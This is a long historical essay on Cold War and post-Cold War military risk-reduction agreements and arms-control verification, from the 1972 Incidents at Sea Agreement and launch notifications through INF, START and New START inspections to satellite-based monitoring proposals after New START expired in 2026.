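At sea the trouble came mostly from individual captains and pilots. Soviet and American ships bumped each other, aimed lights at each other's bridges and practised attacks on each other. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several low passes over the carrier USS *Essex* and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. A captain in such an encounter had seconds to decide whether the other side was showing off or attacking.

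The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 gave the US and Soviet navies the same rules. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), ships must keep clear of the other side's formations and of ships launching aircraft, and must use agreed signals. Neither ships nor aircraft may simulate attacks, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to another FAS page. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and delegations meet every year to review them.

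These meetings continued even when relations were very poor. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a case from April 1980, months after the invasion of Afghanistan, when American officials counted eight Soviet violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the meeting was the place to seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the sightseeing. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Soviet navy had stopped practices the Americans complained about, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

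Pedrozo cites an estimate that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. He also notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 war without a serious incident, and gives the agreement part of the credit. Relations were improving in the early 1970s for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the agreement contributed. The rules did not apply to submerged submarines, and they did not settle disputes over where a ship may sail. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed.

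The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of June 1989 extended the idea to land forces and new equipment. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, notes that military officers led the negotiations for the first time. The agreement covers troops who stray across a border, hazardous use of lasers, harassment in agreed "special caution areas", and interference with command and control networks. American and Soviet officials told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement dealt only with unintentional acts (*Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*).

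The clause on networks is the closest that any of these agreements came to the systems through which commanders give orders. The treaty text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems transmitting signals and information for the control of the other side's forces. Article VI sets out what happens next:

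1. Soldiers near the other side's forces detect interference that could injure them or damage their equipment.
2. If they believe those forces are causing it, they may tell them.
3. The other side checks. If its own activities are the cause, it must act quickly to stop them.

The report in the second step is optional, perhaps because a unit that reports jamming also confirms that the jamming works. The clause applies only in peacetime and only between forces near each other, so it seems to exclude an intrusion from another continent. It is uncertain how the clause would apply to a fault in an AI system. It also gives neither side information about how the other's network works when nothing is wrong.

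### Announcing missile launches

The hotline was for leaders, so routine notices needed a separate office. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, linked by satellite to exchange documents. They opened on 1 April 1988. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, in *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, stresses that the centres have no role in managing a crisis. At first they were required to carry only two kinds of message, both about missile launches under the agreements of 1971 and 1972. Either side could send others as a sign of goodwill, and later treaties added many more.

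The 1971 agreement required notice only of launches towards the other party, so the Soviet Union could fire a missile across Siberia without giving notice. American and Soviet negotiators had already drafted a broader rule for the future START treaty on strategic missiles when Secretary of State George Shultz proposed, in mid-May 1988, signing that part separately. He and Shevardnadze did so on 31 May. The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of either type, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stays valid for four days if the launch is delayed.

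For a launch from land, the notice gives the launch area. For a launch at sea, it need only give a quadrant of the ocean or a particular sea or bay, because the drafters wanted to warn the other side of the missile without revealing exactly where the submarine was.

This modest agreement has lasted unusually well. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found no reported disruption since 1988, and they believe both countries were still sending notices after the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons expired in February 2026. They caution that most compliance information is confidential, so their assessment rests largely on neither side having complained. A notice also can't prove that a launch is a test. Alberque and colleagues point out that under the 2005 India–Pakistan agreement, a country could schedule several launches in one notified window and hide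 a surprise attack among the tests.

### Following an exercise in Europe

In central Europe, governments feared that a military exercise would turn into an invasion. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975, called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary, and the Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging Poland's government, Soviet forces held a huge exercise nearby, Zapad-81. The Soviet notice left out the exercise's name and the number of troops, and other governments could only protest.

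In September 1986, the same 35 states agreed at Stockholm on much firmer rules, which applied from the Atlantic to the Urals. Successive Vienna Documents then lowered the thresholds.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
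| Observers | Voluntary | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspection | None | On request, without a right of refusal | On request, without a right of refusal |

A hypothetical exercise can illustrate how the Stockholm rules worked. In this example, the Soviet Union plans to train 18,000 troops with 350 tanks in Belorussia, starting on 10 September 1988.

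1. By 15 November 1987 it lists the exercise in a calendar that it sends to the other 34 states.
2. By 30 July 1988, 42 days ahead, it sends them a detailed notice with the purpose, dates, area, headquarters and numbers of troops and tanks.
3. Because more than 17,000 troops will take part, it invites up to two observers from each state. They receive a briefing and a map and watch from places that the host chooses. They may bring their own binoculars if the host approves them.
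4. During the exercise American satellites photograph far more vehicles than the notice suggested. The United States requests an inspection and gives its reasons.
5. The Soviet Union has to answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, from the air or both.
6. The United States sends its report to all the other states.

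No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. The host could keep inspectors out of sensitive places and military installations, though it was supposed to keep such exclusions few and small. This compromise was workable because inspectors could compare a large army in the open with the notice without seeing inside a headquarters. In August 1987 American officers used the right to inspect for the first time, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. It was also the first time Moscow had accepted inspections on its territory that it could not refuse.

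The rules restrained some military activity, though they did not limit armies themselves. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed it in the calendar the year before, and exercises with more than 75,000 required a further year's warning. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information about forces and a procedure for asking a state about unusual military movements, with a reply due within 48 hours. Austria used this procedure in June 1991, when the Yugoslav army moved against Slovenia. Yugoslavia had to explain its actions, but the fighting continued.

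### Able Archer, an exercise with almost no troops

In the exercise Able Archer, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised requesting and receiving permission to use nuclear weapons. The exercise took place mainly in headquarters and over communications links, and that year it included new message formats and simulated moves through the alert levels. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Soviet intelligence officers in Western capitals had orders to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack.

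Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that American intelligence had underestimated the danger, and that Soviet leaders may have feared an attack. Some historians disagree, including Simon Miles, who argued in 2020 that Soviet officers monitored the exercise competently and knew it was an exercise. The alert is well established, but there is much less evidence about what leaders in Moscow believed.

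Helsinki's rules did not cover the exercise because they were based on the number of troops on manoeuvres, and Stockholm's would not have covered it either. A command-post exercise can involve the most frightening decisions an alliance could make without moving any tanks. Soviet listeners could hear much of the radio traffic, but they could be sure the release orders were pretend only if they knew the procedures and intentions of the people sending them.

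### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It rose steeply to about 1,450 kilometres. The Russian radar crew at Olenegorsk thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine, perhaps meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. The crew passed on the warning, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen.

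Norway had told Russia and other states about the launch weeks earlier. The notice reached the foreign ministry in Moscow but not the radar crew, so the crew treated a harmless launch as an unannounced one. The 1988 agreement did not apply because it covered only American and Russian strategic missiles, and this was a scientific rocket from a third country.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the incident was. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and many writers have since described the incident as the closest Russia came to launching by mistake. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Russia came close and suspects that Yeltsin exaggerated the incident. Even if Podvig is right, a correct and timely notice failed to prevent the alarm because nobody delivered it to the people who needed it.

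### What stayed closed

None of these agreements let one side see how the other's warning computers identified an attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after it misclassified sunlight on clouds as their engine flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The incident became public only after the Cold War. Neither Washington nor Moscow could examine the other's software for such faults, although each would have suffered from them.

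Launch authority was just as well hidden. President Eisenhower had allowed some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, and the US government kept this from the public for decades. The two sides were a little more open about use-control devices, such as the coded locks that stop a crew from arming a weapon without permission. In December 1962 an American official, John McNaughton, described these locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But neither side had to show that it had installed the locks or that they worked.

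The most striking secret was a Soviet system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Its purpose was to make sure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Most of what is publicly known comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, who describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis the leaders or the General Staff switch the system on.
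2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and tremors of nuclear explosions, while the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff.
3. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
4. The crew launches command rockets, which radio firing orders to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

Accounts differ over how much the crew can decide for itself, and a fully automatic version was apparently considered but not built. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since they could wait out a doubtful warning and still count on retaliation. It could not deter the United States, which was not told about it. An American planner might have wrongly believed that destroying Moscow's command posts would prevent a response, and he could not have learned otherwise from launch notices or exercise calendars. Bruce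 Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described the system publicly in 1993.

### The detargeting pledge of 1994

On 14 January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin declared in Moscow that they would order their strategic missiles detargeted by 30 May. The commitment was political, with no treaty text, inspections or data exchange behind it. Detargeting was an unusual subject for arms control because it concerned what was stored in a missile's computer.

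Before 1994, the guidance computers of missiles on alert held the data needed to fly to their wartime targets. The United States removed this data from its Trident and Peacekeeper missiles. The older Minuteman III could not stay on alert without a target, so crews set it to a point in the open ocean. Russia said it had given its missiles a setting with no target. With these changes, a missile launched by accident should not land on a city.

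Neither government could check that the other had done this, because changing a missile's targets has no visible effect outside the silo. An inspector would have had to read the guidance computer, which could have exposed the war plan and details of the missile's software. The result could also have been out of date within seconds. Blair told Congress in 1997 that Russian commanders could restore the targets in about ten seconds.

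Blair also objected that a Russian missile launched without authorisation would automatically return to its wartime target. If he was right, the pledge did not help in the case it was meant for. The American ocean setting was a more useful precaution, and it protected Russian cities whether or not Moscow could confirm it. But Clinton also repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, a claim that depended on Yeltsin's word and could stop being true within seconds. Clinton and the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin made a similar pledge in 1998, with the same weaknesses.

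### The warning centre that never opened

The Norwegian rocket increased interest in sharing warning data directly. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange information on missile launches that their warning systems detected. A temporary version worked well around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date. Russian and American officers sat together at a base in Colorado and watched American warning data.

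In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. According to Alberque and colleagues, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would staff it around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support. The centre would first cover launches of American and Russian long-range missiles, then add shorter-range missiles and launches by other countries. For each ballistic missile, it would report the time and place of launch, the missile's general class and direction, and where and when it should land. A second memorandum that December added notices before and after launches, including space launches.

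With such a centre, a Russian officer who saw an unexpected rocket on radar could have asked what American satellites had seen. This would have helped most with third countries' launches and faults in one side's sensors, and less if Russia suspected the United States itself, because an attacker would be unlikely to report its own missiles. The centre would not have revealed how either side's systems distinguished a missile from a patch of sunlight, because the two sides planned to share only what those systems had detected.

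The project stalled in 2001. The Bush administration gave priority to missile defence, which Russia opposed, and the two governments could not agree on funding, taxes or who would be liable for accidents. In April 2008 Bush told Putin he worried that a missile test could be misunderstood and lead to nuclear war. Talks resumed under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

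## Inspectors, data exchanges and their loss, 1987–2026

For forty years the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors at its military sites as spies. In September 1986, at Stockholm, it agreed to allow inspections of its army exercises, with no right to refuse them. In December 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which allowed American inspectors to visit its missile bases, watch its crews burn rocket motors, and be stationed outside one of its missile factories for up to thirteen years.

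### Why Gorbachev accepted inspectors

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms competition and needed agreements that the US Senate would approve. He also wanted to remove the American Pershing II ballistic missiles from Europe. NATO had begun deploying them, along with American cruise missiles, in late 1983 in response to the Soviet deployment of the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. A Pershing II fired from West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, which left Soviet commanders very little time to assess a warning. American negotiators had required from the start that any agreement be "effectively verifiable", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, so Moscow had to admit inspectors to get rid of the Pershings.

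Soviet officials at first tried to conceal the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986, and the result strengthened those of Gorbachev's advisers who thought secrecy was harming the country. Many officers still disliked the idea of foreigners on their bases. In August Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to announce in Stockholm that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its territory. Sending Akhromeyev probably made it harder for the armed forces to resist. At the Reykjavik summit in October, the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspections of missiles in principle.

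Working toward a complete ban helped the two sides. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a ban can be easier to verify than a limit, because a state has fewer secrets to protect. The location of an SS-20 base is useful to an attacker only while the base has SS-20s. Inspectors also don't have to establish a total under a ban, because a single missile found after the deadline is a violation.

The United States also had secrets to protect. In early 1987 it proposed short-notice inspections at almost any suspicious site. When Soviet negotiators indicated that they might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies objected to having Soviet teams in their buildings, and in August the United States narrowed its proposal.

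### How the INF Treaty worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two sides checked compliance in this order:

1. **Declaration.** At signature each side gave the other the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its missiles, launchers and support sites. It updated the figures every six months.
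2. **Baseline inspection.** In July and August 1988 inspectors went to the declared sites and compared what they found with the figures.
3. **Witnessed elimination.** Crews burned, blew up or crushed the missiles while inspectors watched, and both team leaders signed a report. Soviet crews also launched 72 SS-20s to get rid of them. When a base closed, inspectors came back to confirm that its work with the banned missiles had stopped.
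4. **Short-notice inspection.** A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. An hour after that, the host had to stop moving anything large enough to be or to hide a banned missile. Each side could do this 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five, or 185 times in all.
5. **Permanent monitoring.** Up to 30 inspectors lived beside one factory in each country and checked what came out of its gates.

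The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s and was now assembling a legal missile, the SS-25. They stayed outside the plant but could stop any vehicle that was long enough to carry a banned missile, measure its load and, eight times a year, look inside a missile's canister. They also had an X-ray machine, and in March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how to use it. Soviet managers sent several missiles out without a scan before diplomats settled the dispute.

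Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had once made Pershing rocket motors. They had much less to find there, but the Soviet government wanted equal treatment.

The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s on 11 May 1991, according to Harahan (2019), *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency. By then the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They did not have to destroy the warheads, which each side could remove first and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, adapt for weapons that the treaty did not cover. The inspections also did not cover allied arsenals. West Germany scrapped its Pershing IA missiles by a separate decision, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records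 that nobody used INF procedures to verify this.

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. One stage of the SS-25 looked almost the same from the outside as a stage of the SS-20. Both missiles travelled in closed canisters on large wheeled launchers, and SS-25 units moved into some former SS-20 bases. The SS-25 was longer, but a long canister can hold a shorter missile, so an American inspector at one of these bases might be unable to rule out an SS-20 inside a canister of the right size for an SS-25.

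The two sides used neutron radiation to distinguish SS-20 missiles from SS-25s inside their canisters, because opening every canister would have shown Americans the details of a missile Moscow relied on for retaliation. Some of the plutonium in a warhead splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which pass easily through a canister wall. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles gave off different amounts of neutron radiation in different patterns.

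The procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. Experts from both countries agreed on a detector and on how to use it.
2. In 1989 they measured real missiles of both types to obtain reference readings.
3. At a base, inspectors chose a canister, recorded the natural background and tested the detector with a small radioactive source.
4. They placed the detector at agreed points outside the canister and counted neutrons for an agreed time.
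5. They compared the result with the reference readings.

An invented example shows why the detector could clearly distinguish the two missiles. Suppose the background is 2 counts a second, an SS-25 adds 20 and an SS-20 adds 60. In 100 seconds the detector would record about 2,200 counts with the first missile and 6,200 with the second. Chance variation is about the square root of each total, or 47 and 79, so it could not plausibly explain a gap of 4,000. The reference readings were necessary because warhead designs contain different amounts of plutonium, so three warheads of one design do not simply give three times the reading of one warhead of another.

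The test depended on a lasting physical difference. A missile's warheads do not change between visits, and a crew cannot alter them in the hour after an inspector names a base. Both sides had examined the detector, so neither could blame the reading on the other's equipment, and the missile's owner knew that the device contained no hidden camera.

The detector also revealed very little. Mayhew and colleagues explain that radiation from an intact warhead can disclose its internal structure, and that one remedy is to use a sensor too crude to pick up such detail. A neutron count is that crude. A precise gamma-ray record would have shown the inspectors much more about how Soviet engineers built their warheads.

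A cheat could have beaten the neutron test by putting a single warhead on an SS-20 or packing the canister with material that absorbs neutrons. But the missile would still have had to get past the inspectors at Votkinsk or survive from a hidden stock. The Soviet side also had to make its missiles visible to American satellites. Up to six times a year, on request, crews at an SS-25 base had to open the shelter roofs within six hours and leave the missiles in the open until twelve hours after the request. Inspectors needed the neutron reading only to answer the one question that these other measures left open.

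### START I and the life of a missile

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) on 31 July 1991. It limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Inspection was more delicate than under a ban because both countries meant to keep weapons of the kind the treaty covered.

Mayhew and colleagues describe the resulting system as following each weapon from the day it entered the accounts to the day its owner destroyed or converted it. Regular data exchanges showed the state of the forces at a particular moment. Notifications sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers reported changes between exchanges, such as a missile leaving a factory or moving to another base. Mobile intercontinental missiles also carried unique identifiers, in effect serial numbers that inspectors could read.

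If the accounts list missile 417 at one base and an inspector finds it at another with no notice of a transfer, the owner must explain the discrepancy. A missile whose number appears nowhere in the accounts is strong evidence of a secret stock. To avoid such discoveries, a cheat would need separate factories, depots and crews for the undeclared missiles, and satellites or spies might notice any of these.

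START I also settled a dispute over encrypted telemetry that SALT II's vague rules had left open. With a few exceptions, each side had to broadcast its missiles' test data without encryption, then give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

The treaty had twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, as well as permanent monitoring at factories. Some teams checked the data, while others counted the warheads on a missile or visited a site that was not supposed to have any missiles. At exhibitions, the owner displayed a weapon so that inspectors could learn to recognise it. The inspection protocol runs to 74 pages. The rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* rely heavily on size. Inspectors could confirm the number and type of declared items and check that no others of the kind were present. They used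 agreed dimensions to decide what to look inside, so a box too small to hold a missile stage could stay closed.

Drafters listed the tools just as carefully. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* includes a neutron detector and specifies the satellite receivers down to their spare batteries and manuals in English and Russian. This partly protected the host, because inspectors could not bring a device that the host had never examined.

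### Warheads under a cover

START I entered into force in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the United States and Russia negotiated a simpler successor instead of extending START I mainly because of cost. The two countries signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

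| | INF Treaty, 1987 | START I, 1991 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a missile | Not covered | A fixed number for each type | The actual number on each missile |
| Regular inspections | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 | 15 a year to check data and 10 to count warheads, plus other kinds | 18 a year |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitoring | Permanent monitoring | Notice of missiles leaving |
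| Telemetry | No exchange | Nearly every test flight | Up to five flights a year |

The change in the first row was the most important. START I assigned each missile type a number of warheads, and inspectors checked that a particular missile did not carry more. Under New START, as the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* explains, both countries reported the number actually loaded. A state that took two warheads off a missile could now report a lower count, but the other side needed a way to check it.

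*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report, describes how inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles. They chose a missile, and the crew exposed its front section, either in the launcher or in a nearby building. The warheads sat under a soft or hard cover that hid their shape and surface. Inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the declared number. If the host said an object under the cover was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles might conceal more warheads than there were bumps.

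Each side could make ten visits of this kind a year to operational bases, and eight more to places such as depots, test ranges and closed sites. These visits were too few to count everything. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the other side checked one missile at random on each of ten visits, inspectors would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year. If only one missile in twenty was overloaded, the chance would be about 40 per cent in the first year and 64 per cent after two. A small, brief violation might well go undetected, but the risk of being caught would grow with the violation's size and duration.

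Mobile launchers remained a weak point. Once inspectors had named a base, the host had an hour to lock it down, and American teams saw that this often gave Russian crews enough time to drive launchers out. The limits did not cover stored warheads or any shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Baker found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. This is a good record, though it would not include any undetected deception. Morić and Korda add that inspections rarely catch a violation directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is usually a better sign of one.

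### Tanks and open skies

In *Verification Technologies* (May 1991), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called inspections and similar measures "a regular feature" of arms control. They had spread to conventional forces in November 1990, when 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited each alliance's forces between the Atlantic and the Urals to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

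Every year each government gave the others a list of its units, down to the level of a regiment, with the location and equipment of each. Inspectors could then visit a declared site at short notice and count the equipment there. The host could not refuse these visits, but it could refuse a request to search elsewhere. As under START, rules based on physical size protected much of what was secret. Inspectors had no right to enter a space whose only door was two metres wide or less, because a tank could not fit through it. A headquarters could therefore keep its map room closed while inspectors examined the vehicles outside.

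The parties to the CFE Treaty destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the mid-1990s. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Much of this equipment was visible to satellites, but the data exchange and inspections did not include it. The treaty made it much harder to prepare a surprise attack in Europe unnoticed, but it did not cover how commanders would decide to begin one.

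The Open Skies Treaty of 24 March 1992 revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal in a form that Moscow could accept. States could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory and photograph it. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice, and the host could object to a route for reasons of flight safety but not secrecy. Officers from the host country were on board, and every party could buy copies of the pictures.

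Ordinary cameras on Open Skies flights could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres. According to a 1996 government table that Morić and Korda reprint, this is sharp enough to identify a type of vehicle but not to analyse its construction, which takes a resolution of less than half a centimetre. American satellites could already take sharper photographs, so the flights were more useful to countries without satellites. Governments could also show each other the images without exposing an intelligence source. By 2020 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights.

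### How the access ended

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | Russia suspends its participation in the CFE Treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The United States leaves the INF Treaty |
| March 2020 | New START inspections stop because of the pandemic |
| 22 November 2020 | The United States leaves the Open Skies Treaty |
| 18 December 2021 | Russia leaves the Open Skies Treaty |
| 21 February 2023 | Putin announces that Russia is suspending New START |
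| 7 November 2023 | Russia leaves the CFE Treaty, and NATO members suspend it |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires |

The CFE Treaty declined mostly for political reasons. Its limits were based on two alliances, one of which had dissolved, and NATO members would not ratify an updated version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The United States left Open Skies after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. In both cases, inspectors or cameras could still count vehicles.

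The INF dispute had more to do with verification. The right to inspect had expired in 2001. From 2014 the State Department said that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces this finding through successive annual reports. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had first flown the missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships, and then a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, so neither test looked illegal on its own. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers, but they could not tell from a stationary canister how far the missile would fly.

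Russia had its own complaint, about an American missile-defence base in Romania. The launchers there belonged to a family that warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the base lacked the software and fire-control equipment to launch a Tomahawk. Russian officials could photograph the launchers, but the photographs could not show whether the software was missing. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk from a launcher of the same family. The test did not prove that the Romanian base could have done the same, but it did nothing to settle Russian doubts.

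Mayhew and colleagues blame the treaty's collapse partly on both governments' failure to make full use of its consultative commission. They conclude that states should raise doubts early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public. The advice is sensible, but it is unclear whether more talks would have helped much if, as Washington believed, Russia had already deployed the missile.

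Inspections under New START ended in stages. Both sides agreed to pause them in March 2020, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. When the United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, citing Western restrictions on flights and visas. When Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, he accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. Ukrainian drones had struck one of Russia's bomber bases two months earlier. The transparency-security trade-off had worsened for Moscow, although neither the bases nor what inspectors were allowed to do there had changed.

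Russia said it would respect the numerical limits, but the United States stopped sending its own data and notifications in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty. American officials still reported in January 2025, with high confidence, that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for one year after the treaty ended. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

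*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) shows the wider trend. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, by how closely anyone checked compliance. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements had no oversight arrangements.

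These figures come from a two-day research exercise and count agreements, not inspections. Inspections may continue today under a treaty from the 1990s, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so verification can continue through a decade with no new agreements. The explanation is also debatable. Wan and colleagues write that verification needs mutual trust at a time of great vulnerability, but they also say that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from cheating and no other way of detecting it. The second account fits 1987 better. Reagan and Gorbachev accepted thirteen years of mutual inspection because they would not rely on trust.

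### Monitoring without inspectors

Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, accept that Russia will not readmit inspectors soon. They propose an interim agreement that keeps New START's limits, restores its data exchanges, and uses satellites to verify compliance. Under SALT, each side promised only not to obstruct the other's satellites, but Morić and Korda want what they call cooperative technical means, in which the owner of a weapon displays it to a satellite passing overhead.

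A check on a missile silo might go like this:

1. The inspecting side names the silo and a short period when its satellites will pass.
2. The host opens the silo door, and the satellites look for a missile.
3. If the question is how many warheads the missile has, the crew takes off its nose covering and leaves the warheads exposed during the pass.
4. Analysts compare the pictures with the declared numbers.

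Crews would paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch the air bases, and an AI program would identify and count the bombers. When the weather cleared, optical satellites would read the codes. The host could also lay metal chains across the access roads at warhead stores. Passing trucks would shift the chains, and a later radar image would show that they had moved.

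Commercial satellites with a resolution of 30 centimetres can photograph the inside of an open silo or submarine hatch, but Morić and Korda are not certain that the images can show whether a missile is there. In one image of a submarine, five bumps in the open tubes might be missile canisters or seals to keep out water. Government satellites take sharper images. Independent analysts studied a photograph that President Trump posted in August 2019 and worked out that an American satellite could achieve a resolution of about 10 centimetres. An American laboratory estimated in 2000 that loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours, so satellites would also have to return more than once every 12 hours to be sure of photographing the loading.

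Morić and Korda concede that a satellite could not distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy, but argue that the count would still set an upper limit, since a state has little reason to display more warheads than it has. They also admit that their system would at first be less likely than inspections to detect violations, and could miss the movement of a few weapons.

Other research supports a more limited role for remote monitoring. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) write in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* that remote methods may complement inspections and make them less intrusive. Mayhew and colleagues expect the next agreements to count warheads themselves, including those in storage. They consider satellites less effective for this than for counting missiles and bombers because warheads are much smaller.

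Morić and Korda's best evidence is the American assessment of January 2025, made nearly five years after the last inspection. It suggests that a large build-up would be hard to hide. But American officials could draw on every kind of intelligence, as well as on what inspectors had learned over the previous decades, which goes out of date as Russia replaces its missiles. The officials also ruled out only large-scale activity, which is easier than checking a limit of 1,550 warheads.

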